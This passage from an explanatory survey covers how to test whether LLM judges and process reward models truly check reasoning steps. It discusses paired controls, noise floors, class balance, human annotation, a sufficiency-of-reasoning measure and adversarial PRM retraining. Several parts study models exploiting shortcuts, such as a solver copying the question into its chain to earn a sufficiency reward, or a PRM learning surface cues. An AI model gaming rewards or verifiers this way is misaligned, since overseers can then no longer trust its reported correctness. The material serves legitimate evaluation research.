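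Krumdick and colleagues also edited references so that they led to wrong answers. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement fell to 0.21 with these references, from 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. The judges wrongly rejected many correct responses, as expected if they were comparing answers. This edit would also be a good control for any verifier that receives a reference, because an error in the reference doesn't affect whether a reasoning chain is sound.

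*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some evidence that checking doesn't depend entirely on solving. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, a model that accepts every step would score the same on both measures, and one that gets fewer than half of its steps right could score higher on judging by rejecting them all. Comparing how often a model accepts correct steps with how often it accepts faulty ones would be more informative.

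A more direct test would have the verifier attempt each question several times, then measure its gap on the questions it never solves. A verifier that checks chains by re-solving the question would reach wrong answers on these, so it should reject the correct chains as well as most of the faulty ones. If the tested verifier still separates matched errors from sound steps, re-solving can't be the explanation.

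### Paired tests and repeat runs

Each chain should be its own control. For question i, let aᵢ be 1 if the verifier accepts the correct chain and 0 if it rejects it, and let bᵢ be the same for the faulty chain. Let aᵢ′ and bᵢ′ be the verdicts after the edit. The question's contribution to the fall in the gap is

Dᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) − (aᵢ′ − bᵢ′).

The mean of the Dᵢ is the fall in the gap, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n.

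Pairing intact and shuffled chains by question makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose the invented verifier B judged 200 questions. If the intact and shuffled chains came from different questions, the standard error of its one-point fall would be about 6 points. With paired questions, and 5 percent of verdicts changing in each group, it would be about 2.2 points. The 95 percent interval would then run from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 5, which is narrow enough to conclude that B depends little on order. A non-significant result with the larger error would be almost uninformative.

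Some verdicts change even when the input doesn't, as Zhang and Wu found when they repeated their judge's run on the original chains. A test needs this repeat run to measure its noise floor. Krumdick and colleagues took the majority verdict of five runs, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. If a judge accepts a chain 70 percent of the time, two single runs disagree 42 percent of the time, and two five-run majorities still disagree 27 percent of the time.

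Even if a PRM always gives the same input the same score, that score may depend on which random shuffle or filler sentence the tester chose. Testing several versions of each edit shows how much of an effect comes from that choice. Paraphrases and a neutral prompt help separate the effect of the claims from the effects of wording and instructions.

### Balanced classes and human checks

Unbalanced classes can make the weaker verifier look better, just as they raised lenient judges' scores on GSM8K. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3 percent of which contained one. The first judge was 85 percent accurate and had a gap of 61 points, while the second was 90 percent accurate but had a gap of 49 points.

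Using one correct and one faulty chain per question balances the classes and matches them on topic and difficulty, but it doesn't make the errors representative. A verifier can have a large gap on obvious miscalculations and almost none on subtle errors, so results should give the gap for each kind of error separately.

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a benchmark where 80 percent of the chains contain an unsupported or illogical step. They scored verifiers by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes. A verifier that rejected every chain would score about 44. Three of the four language models scored lower than that when they gave one verdict on the whole chain.

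All four models did better when they judged each step separately and the test combined the results. PaLM 2 rose from 61.9 to 76.4 and GPT-3 from 35.6 to 71.9. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar difference. A single judge of the whole solution agreed poorly with people, but a group of five judges agreed well, with one checking the answer and four checking the steps for different kinds of error. As with Mittal and Arike's judges, a model that does poorly when giving one overall verdict can still be able to check individual steps.

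People also need to confirm that each edit had its intended effect. They should know the intended rule but not the verifier's score, because choosing cases by score biases the check, as it did in PRM-BiasBench. They have to confirm that a shuffled chain's new order is invalid and that a paraphrase keeps every claim the same.

Annotators won't always agree. Jacovi and colleagues had five people label each chain and set aside any chain with a step on which fewer than three gave the same label. This removed 18 percent of the chains, though these were answers to open questions, where disagreement is more likely than in arithmetic. Removing doubtful cases before running any verifier avoids tuning the test to the results.

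Jacovi and colleagues do not define logical correctness for steps that follow a logical error, whereas *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts the chain as faulty from the error onwards. Either rule can work, but anyone who scores every step must state which one they use. Scoring only the first faulty step avoids the need to choose between them.

### Sufficiency of reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a reasoning chain alone leads a verifier to an answer, which they call sufficiency of reasoning. The test measures the chain rather than the verifier, but it also helps to interpret tests of verifiers.

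The test first removes the stated answer y from the chain t, which gives a cleaned chain t′. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, then follows the cleaned chain to an answer twice, once with the question q and once without it. The score is

SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise,

where ŷ is the verifier's answer. The verifier may also reply that it found no answer. If the chain is sufficient, seeing the question should add nothing.

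The pens chain passes because its three calculations lead to 6 with or without the question. A chain that reads "find the total, take off the discount and divide by the number of people" fails because the verifier can only work out the answer using the numbers in the question.

Yu and colleagues used the test to see how a solver's chains change when training rewards only right answers. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, sufficiency fell on 17 of 40 tasks. For eight tasks where sufficiency had been close to zero, they first fine-tuned the model on 512 worked solutions from a stronger model. Sufficiency then reached about 0.75 by the end of training, compared with less than 0.1 without this step.

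A chain can score high even when its reasoning is wrong. For example, the chain 12 × 3 = 46; 46 − 6 = 40; 40 ÷ 5 = 8 leads clearly to 8, so it is sufficient, but its first step is wrong. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a chain can score well with some steps missing. As written, the formula also gives 1 when the verifier finds no answer either time.

Removing the answer by exact match causes problems too. It leaves the last calculation in place, and in the pens chain it could delete the 6-dollar discount because the answer is also 6.

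A solver that earns a reward for sufficiency might learn to copy the question into its chain, so Yu and colleagues also tested a stricter version that removes both the answer and paraphrases of the question. Scores still rose during training, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain. The result doesn't seem to depend much on the verifier, since scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.97. A paired t-test also found no significant difference between the two in how much sufficiency changed (p = 0.19), but this is weaker evidence because a test on 40 tasks can miss a real difference. Both verifiers come from OpenAI and may share tendencies.

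Xu and colleagues could also refine their test of removing the question by sorting the chains by sufficiency. If a verifier uses the question, removing it should shrink the verifier's gap more on insufficient chains than on sufficient ones.

### Testing a repair

A developer who finds a shortcut can retrain the verifier on examples where the shortcut fails. Juneja and colleagues automate this with two models, a generator and a verifier called a process reward model (PRM). The generator rewrites a correct step and gets 1 point if the new step is wrong but the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 point for each right verdict and loses 1 for each wrong one. Half of the steps used to train the PRM are correct. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect old errors as it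 learns to detect new ones.

They then used the PRM to guide four solvers on five sets of mathematics problems. They report that average accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with the best rival PRM, and 5.3 points higher on problems unlike those in training. Weighting the five sets equally, the average gain in their table is only 2.3 points. They say the 5.3-point gain was on JEEBench, a set of Indian entrance-exam problems, but their table shows a gain of about 3.1 points there and about 5.2 on OlympiadBench. On MATH500, which resembles the training problems, the new PRM did slightly worse than its rival.

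Higher solver accuracy is useful, but it isn't direct evidence that the PRM checks the steps. A PRM can guide a solver better because it predicts better which partial solutions will succeed, or because it has learned what the generator's errors look like. The labels could also encourage a shortcut, because an automatic program assigns them largely by comparing each step with the reference step. The PRM might therefore learn to penalise unusual but valid steps.

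Two other results are more relevant. The PRM agreed with human labels for individual steps better than its rivals did on part of PRM800K, a collection of annotated solutions, although naturally occurring errors can still come with cues such as length. Juneja and colleagues also trained a solver on the PRM's scores. That solver reached 86.8 percent on MATH500, compared with 83.0 percent for training with the rival PRM and 80.0 percent for training with a reward for correct answers. Training gives a solver many chances to exploit a shortcut, so this result suggests that the PRM has none that is both easy to find and severely damaging.

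A direct retest would compare the PRM before and after adversarial training on kinds of edit that neither the generator nor the developers used, such as the crossed pens questions, chains without their last step, or human-written wrong steps beside right answers. New examples of the same kinds wouldn't be enough, because the PRM may have learned to recognise those edits. If the gap grows from 40 to 70 points on the generator's errors but only from 40 to 42 on the new ones, the PRM has mostly learned to detect the generator's errors. The retest also has to check that the PRM still accepts correct chains after harmless edits, since training on thousands of altered steps may make it more likely to reject any alteration.

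The failure cases reported by Juneja and colleagues may be a good starting point for these controls. Their PRM often failed to flag solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions. In one, the solver said that the terms of a series alternate in sign and shrink towards zero, and concluded from the alternating series test that the series converges. That argument is valid for the sum of (−1)ⁿ / √n, but not for the series in the example, where the sign stays the same for longer and longer runs of terms. The same sentence can therefore be paired with both series, as a sound step for the first and a faulty step for the second. Items like this need a careful human check, since the paper describes the second series as conditionally convergent when it actually diverges. Each run of terms with the same sign adds or subtracts about 2.
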